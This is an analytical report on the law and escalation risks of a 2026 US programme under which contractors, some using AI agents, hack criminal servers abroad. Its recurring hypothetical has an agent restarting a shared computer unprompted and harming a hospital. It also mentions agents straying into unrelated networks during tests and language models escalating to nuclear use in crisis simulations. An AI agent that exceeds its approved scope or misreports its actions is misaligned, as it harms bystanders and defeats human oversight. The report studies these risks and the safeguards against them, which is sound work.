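The hospital's government would first have to work out from the evidence who carried out the operation, which is technical attribution. It would then have to determine whether the operation legally counts as an act of a state, which is legal attribution. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for when private conduct counts as an act of the state in its 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international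 courts treat much of their content as binding custom.

Whatever a state's own officials do in their official capacity counts as its conduct. Four of the Articles matter most for companies:

- **Article 5** covers people and companies outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms that work as prison guards.
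- **Article 7** makes the state responsible for officials and Article 5 companies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they were acting in their official capacity. A guard who beats a prisoner against the rules commits an act of the state, but a guard who robs a shop on his day off does not.
- **Article 8** covers anyone else who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
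- **Article 11** covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran became responsible for the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 once its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it.

Article 11 seldom fits secret hacking because it requires a state to claim the conduct as its own. Chinese police and security bureaus bought files that i-Soon had stolen in the hope of finding a buyer, but secretly buying the files falls short of claiming the break-in.

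The International Court of Justice set the test for control under Article 8 in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), before the Commission had finished the Articles. The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The Court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. But it held the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports, because the men who laid the mines were paid by the United States and followed direct instructions from its officers.

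In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the Court added that a state must have instructed or effectively controlled each operation in which violations took place. General control over the group is not enough. Serbia had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide.

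Exceeding one's authority matters much more under Article 8 than under Article 5, because Article 7 does not extend to people covered only by Article 8. If a state gives a private group lawful instructions and the group does something else, the state has not ordered the harmful act. According to the commentary, a state does not generally assume the risk that the group will carry out lawful instructions unlawfully. The state remains responsible if it had effective control of the operation and the group merely ignored a particular instruction. The commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

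| What went wrong in the hospital case | If Articles 5 and 7 apply | If only Article 8 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approved the wrong machine | The United States is responsible | The United States is responsible, because the company followed its instructions |
| The company exceeded its approval | The United States is responsible if the company was still acting for the programme | Responsible if officials effectively controlled the operation |
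| The agent restarted the computer unprompted | Same as for the company's own acts | Depends on whether officials had effective control while the agent was running |

Article 5 may not cover a participating company. Investigating criminals and disabling their equipment is police work, which is at least as governmental as guarding prisoners. But Congress has passed no statute for the programme, and Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department lawyer, emphasised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that the memorandum creates no new authorities. The United States could argue that a contract and a presidential memorandum do not amount to empowerment by law. That argument would be weak coming from a government that had signed the approval, and accepting it would reward states for authorising companies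 as informally as possible.

Even under Article 8, the United States would find it hard to deny control. To fit the exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the White House memorandum commits the government to "complete oversight and control" of the companies' work, and a foreign government could quote that phrase. If Washington told the hospital's government that the operation was not its own, it would contradict what it would tell an American judge to claim the exception.

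The Articles deal with the conduct of people and institutions, and an AI agent is neither. The simplest approach is to treat the agent as the company's equipment, so that the company cannot escape responsibility by arguing that no employee chose to restart the computer. The agent restarted it in an attempt to do what the directors had approved, so the restart looks incidental to the mission. An agent that strayed into an unrelated network, as some did during tests in 2026, would be a harder case under Article 8.

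A state is liable only if an act attributed to it also breaches an international obligation. Some obligations depend on intent. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs, for example, concerns coercion, and an accident at a hospital would be hard to describe as coercion. States disagree about whether breaking into a computer abroad violates sovereignty in itself. The United States might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, but a state that assumed the risk cannot use this defence. The United States would also struggle to argue that a straying agent was unforeseen after AI companies' disclosures in the summer of 2026.

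A state that is legally responsible for the harm owes full reparation, but the hospital's government would probably have no court in which to claim it. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction while the Nicaragua case was under way, and never paid damages. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991.

Hack-back raises a different problem because the state has not approved anything. Stanford's internet law centre asked whether the United States might become responsible because Tom Graves's bill requires notice to the FBI. It probably would not under Article 8, since receiving notice is neither instruction nor control. But in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A notice would make it hard for the government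 to claim it did not know.

### What a contractor can say in an American court

The hospital could not easily sue the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows lawsuits over negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims arising in a foreign country and does not count contractors as employees. That leaves the company, which could rely on two defences that the Supreme Court narrowed or clarified in 2026.

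The older defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the government and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had done only what the government asked.

In February 2026 the Court considered *Yearsley* again in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. Detainees had sued the operator of a private immigration detention centre over work they did for nothing or for a dollar a day. When a judge rejected its *Yearsley* defence, the company tried to appeal immediately. The Court ruled that it could not, because *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability rather than immunity from being sued. A hacking company that lost the same argument would have to wait until the case ended, possibly after a trial,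 before it could appeal. The government might intervene to protect state secrets, which could end the lawsuit without a ruling on who was at fault.

A contractor loses the *Yearsley* defence if it exceeded its authority or if the government had no power to confer that authority. In the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas recalled an 1804 case in which the Court made Captain Little of the US Navy pay the owner of a Danish ship he had seized. Little had acted on the navy secretary's orders, but those orders went further than Congress had allowed. If a judge decided that the Justice Department had no legal power to disable a server abroad, a participating company could similarly be liable even if it had followed every instruction.

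The other defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. The military's contract called for that design. *Boyle* protects a manufacturer from state-law claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers.

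*Hencely*, which the Court decided by six votes to three in April 2026, limits how far contractors can extend this reasoning. In 2016 an Afghan employee of a subcontractor to Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at an American base, killing five people. The army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. A wounded soldier sued, and the lower courts dismissed his claim because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court reinstated it, ruling that working for the military in a war zone does not protect a contractor from claims over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised.

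Thomas relied on an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it should cool. The manufacturer can still owe the public a duty to build it safely. An approval to "disable the server" similarly specifies the result and leaves the method to the company, so a company that chose to restart a shared computer could not say the government had made it do so. The company would be safer from liability if the approval described the agent, the methods it could use, and the possibility that other customers shared the machine, because the official who signed it would then have accepted more of the blame.

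Bailey told the Institute for Security and Technology that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions "with no discretion". That condition is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's reason for involving companies, which is their ingenuity. It is even harder to reconcile with using AI agents, which are useful because they choose their own next steps.

Under these rules, a foreign victim such as the hospital is legally better off when a contractor disobeys its instructions than when officials make a bad decision. If the company disobeyed, the hospital can sue it. If the company did exactly what the directors validly approved, *Yearsley* probably protects it, and the government is immune from a lawsuit over harm abroad. Nobody then has to pay unless the hospital's own government takes up the claim.

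Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, worried that such trials would expose military decisions to state judges and juries. Fluor could blame commanders, demand sensitive documents and question officers under oath. A hacking company would have the same incentive to blame the directors. But Alito's argument rested on the federal government's exclusive power to wage war, and the 2026 programme is law enforcement, so the argument would help a company less.

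Congress could replace lawsuits against the company with lawsuits against the government, as it did for contractors in nuclear weapons tests. A similar law for hacking would protect companies from being sued and still give victims someone to sue, if Congress also allowed claims over harm abroad. The Lee–Burchett privateering bill would protect the company without making the government the defendant instead.

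### Lawsuits by victims

In 2008, three Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq, sued CACI, an American contractor that had supplied interrogators there in 2003. They used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in American courts. According to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the prisoners, theirs was the only case by victims of post-9/11 torture to reach trial. The first jury could not agree. In November 2024, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to torture and mistreat prisoners, and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

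An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, but in June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco v. Doe*, which ended modern human rights claims under the statute. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the Court left room for three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, including piracy. The Iraqis argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy because the company had acted cruelly, for profit and without a sovereign's authority. The appeals court had called CACI a modern-day pirate, but on 28 August it rejected the argument and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

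The CACI judgment is therefore no longer a precedent for making contractors pay. The change matters more to a dissident persecuted by a government with a company's help than to the hospital, which would sue over ordinary damage under state law or the CFAA. *Hencely* still allows such suits. But the Iraqis spent 18 years litigating over abuses shown in published photographs, and a victim of secret hacking would start with much less evidence.

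WhatsApp had more success against NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019, partly through WhatsApp's servers. WhatsApp sued under the CFAA and a similar California law, and for breach of its terms of service, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). NSO argued unsuccessfully that it should share its government clients' immunity. The district court found NSO liable in late 2024, and a jury set the damages in 2025.

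CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that the judge later cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The final judgment was $4,447,190. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that the judge refused to suspend the ban while NSO appealed. The appeal was still open in August 2026, when NSO filed another brief, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

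The ban could restrain NSO more than a fine of that size, but only if WhatsApp can prove a breach. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks on its users, and she refused in October. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp had relied on one security investigator and limited the detail in its evidence, which the judge called "a calculated risk". Victims of hacking often have to choose between giving detailed proof and keeping their detection methods secret from the hacker.

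Individuals have been less successful. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, also sued NSO after attacks with Pegasus. In September 2026 a federal court in the same district dismissed their case for the second time, and their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The foreign hospital would have more in common with El Faro than with WhatsApp, a wealthy American company that sued over its own servers.

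NSO's clients were foreign governments, so it could not use the CFAA's exception for American agencies. A participating company could try to use it, but Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) warns that the company might still have to fight a lawsuit over how far the exception goes.

### Foreign prosecutors and the missing indemnity

An American contract is no defence to a hacking charge in the country where the server is located. The law firm Cooley notes that most countries treat unauthorised access as a crime wherever it starts. Deibert expects other governments to charge American contractors, sanction them and put them on wanted lists, as the United States does with hackers who work for its rivals. Employees might be unable to travel to countries that would arrest them, and the company could lose assets or customers abroad.

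Large companies have the most to lose in foreign markets. Jen Ellis, another speaker at the Institute for Security and Technology's event, suggested that they might subcontract the hacking to firms without international business, although it is unclear whether the programme would allow this. Subcontracting would add another company to the chain of delegation and could leave victims with a defendant that cannot afford to pay.

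The memorandum does not mention indemnity, a promise by the government to cover a company's legal costs and damages. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so companies cannot treat it as such a promise, and victims gain no new claim. Each company would have to negotiate protection in its contract, and DiMolfetta reported in mid-October that the issue was still unresolved. The Antideficiency Act, which limits agencies to the money Congress has given them, makes an open-ended promise difficult.

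Money would not remove the risk of criminal prosecution. Cooper and Chertoff note that federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution when they carry out federal duties, but it is unclear whether private staff share it. No such doctrine protects anyone from federal charges, so the government would have to offer assurances in the contract or a side letter, and these would not bind a foreign prosecutor.

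### Proving fault when nobody chose the act

A prosecutor or plaintiff usually has to show that a person meant to cause harm or was careless. When an AI agent restarts a shared computer, its log may record what happened without showing that anyone intended it. A court would have to look for fault in what people did before the restart and while the agent was running.

Criminal intent is the hardest to prove, especially if the agent enters a computer that no employee chose. But some CFAA offences require only intentional access and recklessness about the damage that follows. In the hospital case, the company meant to enter the shared computer. If its approval was invalid or did not cover the access, a prosecutor might need to prove only that the company knowingly ignored the risk to other customers.

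Negligence is easier to adapt to AI agents. The soldier in *Hencely* accused Fluor of negligence in supervising the bomber, giving him tools and keeping him employed. The bomber had checked out tools he did not need for his job, used them to build the bomb, and walked around the base unescorted for almost an hour. A court could similarly ask whether anyone was monitoring an agent and could have stopped it, whether it had passwords or network access that its task did not require, and whether the company kept using the model after learning that it ignored limits. The agent is not an employee, so the legal labels may change, but the company's decisions are comparable.

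A company whose AI agents take hundreds of thousands of actions can expect some to go out of scope, even if no one can predict which. The unpredictability of a particular mistake is therefore a weak defense, and the company should be judged on whether its precautions were reasonable given the expected rate of such mistakes. A court could compare those precautions with safeguards experts have already proposed, such as live monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent.

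Courts could also make the company pay without proof of carelessness. Employers are generally liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer was careful. No settled rule extends this liability to AI agents yet, but doing so would stop a company from reducing its liability simply by replacing a person with software. Companies would object that they might have to pay for a defect hidden in a developer's model, but they are better placed than a hospital to negotiate with the developer over who bears that cost.

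Blame might instead lie with the agent builder, who may have supplied a stop command that did not work, or with the developer, who may have known of a dangerous tendency and hidden it from customers. To find out, the hospital would need the agent's records, the scaffolding and access to the model. Several companies might hold these, and the government might classify them. An expert could use them to rerun the agent from just before the mistake, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, and estimate whether a warning would have prevented it.

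### What Congress has to hear about

When the US military carries out a sensitive cyber operation, the Secretary of War must notify the congressional armed services and defence spending committees in writing within 48 hours. The rule covers, among others, operations with a significant risk of collateral damage, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The committees also receive quarterly briefings on offensive operations. Deibert says commanders must notify Congress of all offensive operations. That overstates the 48-hour rule but is closer to the truth if the briefings are included.

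The 2026 programme has no equivalent, since its breach notices and yearly status reports need go only to the executive branch. The military rule does not apply because the operations belong to law enforcement. The stricter rules on covert action, which require the president to approve each programme in writing and inform the intelligence committees, probably do not apply either, because they exempt "traditional" law-enforcement activities. One could argue that hiring a company to wipe servers abroad is not traditional, but the executive branch would be the first to decide.

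| | Sensitive military cyber operation | Operation under the 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Secretary of War | Company, then programme directors |
| Who receives the report | Committees of Congress | Executive branch officials |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the operation | Immediately for a known breach; yearly for the programme |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Not required |

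Congressional committees can still question the Attorney General, demand documents and withhold money, and the inspectors general of both departments can investigate. These powers are considerable, but a committee has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for.

There may be good reason to ask which targets the directors approve. Bailey said that the memorandum sets no clear limits on which crimes count. Asked whether the programme could be used to spy on foreign groups trying to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it. Jason Kikta, a former military cyber official who spoke at the same event, observed that the safeguards for Americans cover accidental but not deliberate targeting. A yearly report to the White House would be a poor check if the White House itself wanted to stretch the definition of which crimes count.

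Judges could review some operations in advance. Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* (2026) suggests that courts might treat participating companies as "state actors", which would bind them to the same constitutional limits as federal police. Some surveillance would then need a warrant. But foreigners abroad generally lack those protections, so a judge might never review an operation like the one in the hospital case.

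The public would learn even less, because agencies can withhold classified material and many law-enforcement records. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that publicly traded companies may have extra duties to disclose their involvement. Investors might therefore learn that a company has joined the programme, but probably not whom it has hacked. The memorandum does not require anyone to notify a foreign bystander.

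### Work that only officials may do

To prevent some of these problems, American law reserves "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. A 1998 statute defines these functions to include decisions that significantly affect private people's life, liberty or property. A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office gave examples, including combat, directing intelligence operations and directly conducting criminal investigations.

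The last example is awkward for the programme because the government has to call the hacking its own law-enforcement activity to satisfy the CFAA, but also has to show that it is not so governmental that only officials may do it, in order to hire a company. These positions are compatible if officials make the important decisions and the company just carries them out.

In rough terms, the 2011 letter allows a contractor to exercise some judgment if officials have set the range of acceptable choices and regularly oversee its work. Written approval of each operation helps to meet that standard, but the standard is harder to meet when an agent takes thousands of steps overnight, because an official who reads the log the next morning has provided little oversight. If the approval limits the agent to a narrow range of methods and an official can interrupt it, the arrangement looks much more like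 delegated labour than delegated judgment.

These rules mainly guide agencies' managers and contracting officers. A foreign victim could not normally use them to obtain damages. They also do not bind an international court, which would decide for itself whether a company was exercising governmental authority under Article 5.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Deibert argues that private operations create an "accountability gap". Commanders have to report to Congress, but company executives do not. If executives refuse to talk, a committee must subpoena them, and firms will probably cite trade secrets or confidentiality agreements with customers. Officials also spend years learning to deal with lawyers, auditors and inspectors general, whereas a company may see these people as a cost. Former officials can move to the companies they used to supervise. Deibert adds that the Trump administration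 has weakened the oversight offices that ought to catch such problems.

Supporters of supervised contracting can reply that the agency remains answerable. Stener compares hack-back contractors with the private military companies and security-cleared firms that the government already uses, and would keep the contractors under the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. The memorandum requires an official to approve every operation in writing and the government to supervise it. Congress can therefore summon the official who signed instead of pursuing the company's chief executive. Deibert wrote in April 2026, four months before the memorandum set these conditions, and was mainly worried about the Pentagon handing warfare to companies.

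The reply works well for the decision to attack, because a signed document identifies who was responsible if the directors approved the wrong machine. i-Soon's victims could not expect such a record. The reply works less well for what happens afterwards. The agency learns about the operation largely from the company, which may rely on its agent's report, so an official can honestly tell a committee that everything stayed within limits and be wrong.

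The departments could also answer Deibert's objection about subpoenas by refusing to contract with any company that does not agree to give its complete records to inspectors general and the relevant committees. Under the memorandum, the directors must already write reporting requirements that keep the centre "fully apprised" of what companies do, so they could add this condition without new legislation. Congress would do better to write it into law, however, because the directors would have less reason to add it if the records were likely to embarrass them.

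## Escalation: how a delegated operation could widen a conflict

A government that believes a foreign company has attacked it may respond long before any court decides who was responsible. It might arrest the company's staff, hack American firms in return, or treat the break-in as the start of a military attack. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) uses a definition in which escalation happens when a dispute crosses a threshold that at least one side considers important. Escalation can be vertical, as when spying gives way to sabotage, or horizontal, as when a dispute draws in another country.

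Sukin and Hedgecock also distinguish the likelihood of escalation from the intensity of the result. A response one step above a minor hack is still fairly minor, but one step above an air war could be a nuclear strike.

A delegated operation could escalate in at least four ways. The target might take a company's hacking for a military attack, a criminal gang might turn out to have a state's backing, the damage might spread to bystanders, or automated systems on both sides might react faster than officials can consult each other.

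### When a company's hacking looks like a military attack

Suppose a participating company gets approval to enter a foreign telephone network and trace a fraud gang's calls. The network's administrators find the intruder. They can see which machines it entered but not why, and they report it to their government, which is in a tense dispute with the United States. Officials there conclude that American forces are preparing to shut the network down, so they decide to act first.

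They would be right that Washington approved the operation but wrong about its purpose, which was to target only criminals. If a company had hacked back on its own initiative, they would also be wrong about the American government's involvement.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this danger in a crisis between the United States and China. Armed forces break into networks so that they can attack later, and the target can hardly tell this preparation from ordinary spying. A target that discovers an intruder might therefore respond with force, although the article acknowledges that other scholars have found little evidence that hacking provokes such responses.

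Deibert expects private operators to make such misunderstandings more likely, because more operators will be active and all will have reasons to hide. He adds that Russia lowered its threshold for a nuclear response in 2024, and that some cyberattacks could hypothetically meet the new threshold. An operation against scammers is very unlikely to do so. But an intrusion that would cause little alarm at a calm time could be dangerous during a military crisis, so the programme's directors need to be able to pause every operation in a country at short notice.

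### When the gang has a protector

In a second scenario, a company proposes to disable a Russian ransomware gang's servers. Reviewers find rumours of links to Russian intelligence but no clear evidence, so they presume, as the White House memorandum requires, that the gang is independent. The company wipes the servers, which an intelligence service was also using. The service assumes the Americans knew this and retaliates against the company or an American utility.

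A gang can have several kinds of tie to a state, and the memorandum treats most of them alike.

| The gang's tie to the state | Can the US programme target it? | What the state might want to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Officials leave it alone while it robs foreigners | Yes | Very little |
| A corrupt officer protects it for bribes | Yes | Perhaps only the officer's income |
| An intelligence service sometimes gives it tasks | Yes | Hackers and stolen data that the service uses |
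| An intelligence service runs it entirely | No, if clear intelligence shows this | The service's own operation |

These categories are hard to tell apart from outside. Russia imprisoned an officer of one of its security services for taking bribes from cybercriminals. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) treats the case as evidence that the Kremlin wants to preserve its own protection racket, although it looks like a crackdown on corruption. If so, an American analyst who discovered that a gang was paying an officer could not tell whether the money bought one man's silence or the state's protection.

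The law firm Steptoe argues that Russia designs its methods to avoid leaving the "clear intelligence" that the memorandum requires. The presumption that gangs are independent is therefore most likely to be wrong where a state has worked hardest to hide its ties to them.

Identifying the gang is difficult. Nick Carr of Microsoft, who ran a team that investigated cybercrime for almost four years, says that few organisations can repeatedly get attribution right in criminal cases, and that even some government agencies cannot (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*).

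The problem extends beyond Russia. Steptoe points out that US authorities have accused several politicians in Southeast Asia of profiting from scam centres and protecting them. An attack on such a centre could harm the interests of people in government without hitting anything the state officially owns.

A state that hides its ties to a gang cannot complain about an attack on the gang without inviting questions about those ties. It may prefer to accept the loss and help the gang rebuild. That makes open confrontation less likely, but the state could still retaliate covertly.

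### When the damage reaches a third country

In the hospital case, the company's agent restarts the shared computer and the hospital loses its patient records. Doctors send ambulances elsewhere, and a patient dies on the way. Investigators trace the restart to an American company. This would be horizontal escalation, because it draws in the hospital's government, which had no quarrel with the United States but now has to answer to its own public for a death.

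Albania's response to Iranian hacking gives some idea of what such a government might do. Iran launched destructive cyber operations against Albania in 2022 because Albania was hosting a conference of an Iranian opposition group. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, Albania quickly banned Iranian diplomats and considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. It did not invoke the article. Albania had good reason to think that Iran meant to harm it, so a country harmed by accident might respond less severely, especially if Washington promptly admitted the mistake and paid for the damage.

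Operations against botnets could affect many countries at once. Steptoe notes that Microsoft's action against Trickbot and Google's against a proxy network both disabled systems running on devices whose owners may have been innocent. Such owners could suffer first from the criminals who hijacked their machines and then from the operation against those criminals, and might turn to their own governments for help.

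### When machines answer each other

Suppose a company's agent enters a server guarded by an automated defence system. The system disables the machine the agent is using. A second agent takes this for an attack and disables two of the defender's machines. If each response comes within two minutes and disables twice as many machines as the last, the tenth will come within 20 minutes and disable 512 machines. Officials who need an hour to reach each other would be too late to stop the exchange.

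Deibert warns that automated attacks and counterattacks "could take on a life of their own". This is the most speculative of the four routes. The American programme should block it, because every operation needs written approval and an agent that keeps to its approval cannot launch a counterattack. Either side can end a spiral by declining to respond, although it may still suffer from the other's last attack. There would be pressure to relax the approval rule if rivals' agents regularly won such exchanges while American ones waited for approval.

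False warnings could also widen a conflict. The White House memorandum requires companies to notify the government immediately if they discover an imminent cyberattack on American critical infrastructure. A correct warning could prevent a crisis, but an agent as unreliable as those in the 2025 espionage campaign could report an attack that wasn't coming, and start a crisis if officials thought they had only minutes to act. A person should check the evidence behind a warning before anyone responds to it.

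### How often hacking has led to force

Political scientists have mostly found that hacking between states does not lead to armed conflict. Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and their colleagues compiled a dataset, described by the Modern War Institute, of 433 publicly known incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. They drew on news and technical reports and checked one another's classifications. Spying made up 61% of the incidents, simple disruption 28%, and more serious damage 10.7%. The researchers also rated severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths. Few incidents reached five or six, and none went higher.

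The scale measures the harm an operation did, not how the victim responded. A Cato Institute paper that looked more directly at responses, using data from 2000 to 2016, found that cyberattacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint to the tools themselves. The Saltzman Institute's *Erica Borghard Shawn Lonergan in Strategic Studies Quarterly* summarises their 2019 argument that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. This fits with how long it takes to gain access to a target's systems, and with the loss of intelligence when sabotage reveals that access.

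Public opinion may also limit escalation. In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack, even when they thought the two were comparable in scale. Researchers call this kind of barrier between hacking and conventional war a "firebreak".

Wargames with human players suggest something similar. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which military officers and university students played China and the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Results were more mixed when other participants played companies and hackers.

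In *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues (2022) found that a state was more likely to respond violently when its challenger used a proxy, whether or not the proxy had been violent first. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, reported on related work that proxies can partly insulate their sponsors from the violence that follows. However, many of these proxies were armed groups, and a firm that disables servers is much less threatening than a militia.

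Sukin and Hedgecock ran survey experiments on proxies and hacking with cadets at the US Military Academy. They tested how people respond to an attack that its sponsor can deny, even if everyone knows who was behind it. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after deniable attacks than after undeniable ones, but they preferred less intense responses. The cadets were responding to hypothetical scenarios, and a president might choose differently. Still, the result would explain how scholars can disagree about whether deniable attacks are dangerous, since some look at how often states retaliate and others at how hard.

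### Do the findings apply to companies and agents?

The dataset of 433 incidents leaves out attacks by criminals and other non-state actors, although it marks incidents that a third party initiated. It also ends in 2020, before AI agents could do much hacking. The Institute for Defense Analyses reviewed earlier research in the same series and stresses that this research concerned rival states with long histories of hostility. Such states may have learned to interpret each other's hacking, whereas the hospital's government may have no experience of American operations.

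The risk of escalation also depends on the number of operations. If an event never occurs in 433 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% (roughly 3 divided by 433, at the 95% confidence level). If the American programme approved 2,500 operations a year, about 17 of them would exceed level six on the severity scale at that rate. The real figure should be far lower, because most operations would presumably target scammers' servers and the directors may not approve any that are likely to kill. But the historical record is too small to show that thousands of operations a year would be safe.

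Past restraint also depended on officials who knew what else was happening between the two countries. When a human contractor follows an approved plan, officials still make the important choices, so the findings about that restraint probably apply fairly well. They apply less well to hack-back, where a company decides alone. They offer hardly any evidence about an AI agent that goes beyond its approved targets, because nobody weighs the political consequences before it acts.

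### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) is an early example, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes its design. Five models each played eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, which began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none calmed the situation over a game.

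Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated readily. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear threats or gestures. Claude went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side yield.

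Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

The games included accidents that resemble an agent exceeding its orders. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player who had made the choice knew it was a mistake. Similarly, if a government's agent attacked the wrong network, the opponent would see the attack but would have to trust the government's explanation that it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

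The wording of a scenario also affects how far models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute between allies over Greenland and found that models escalated much less when the prompt emphasised norms. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

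Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. An official who received cautious advice might therefore have got quite different advice by asking again.

Such games can reveal weaknesses that developers should fix, such as sensitivity to deadlines or an unwillingness to concede, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a real war is. The models choose from a fixed menu, whereas real officials can stall, telephone the other side or invent a compromise. A hacking agent also has a much narrower job than a simulated president, and none of the 2026 studies tested agents conducting cyber operations. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and the new ones may behave differently. The studies are most relevant to a government that lets a model recommend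 how to respond to an attack. Such a government should test the model repeatedly on reworded versions of the same crisis.

### Keeping operations out of each other's way

Deconfliction could stop some of these chains early. Before a company acts, other agencies check whether they have an interest in the same machine. An intelligence service might be secretly reading a gang's messages on the server the company wants to wipe, or the FBI might be about to arrest the gang's leader. Someone then has to decide which operation goes ahead.

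Each new operation can interfere with every operation already under way. Ten operations make 45 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. A computer could easily check them all for conflicts if every agency entered its operations in one register, but intelligence agencies may be reluctant to list their most secret footholds. Even when a company is only told not to touch a certain server, it can guess that someone else is using it. A dishonest employee like Trenchant's Peter Williams could sell that information.

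The published part of the White House memorandum requires checks with American agencies but not with allies. The State Department could consult allies, but each consultation would take time and reveal the operation to more people. Without consultation, a company might destroy evidence that an ally's police had spent a year collecting.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they can move between servers. If an agent follows a gang from a server that officials have checked to one they have not, the earlier check no longer applies, and the agent's operators would have to pause it and ask officials to check the new server. A former military cyber commander told Breaking Defense that overseeing even the Senate's smaller pilot would require significant attention from people, not AI.

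Operations that are harmless individually can also look threatening together. If three companies disable three Russian gangs' servers in the same week, each with proper approval, the Russian government may see a coordinated campaign. Reviewers who examine one proposal at a time could miss this, so they should also check how many operations are affecting each country.

### Retaliation against companies

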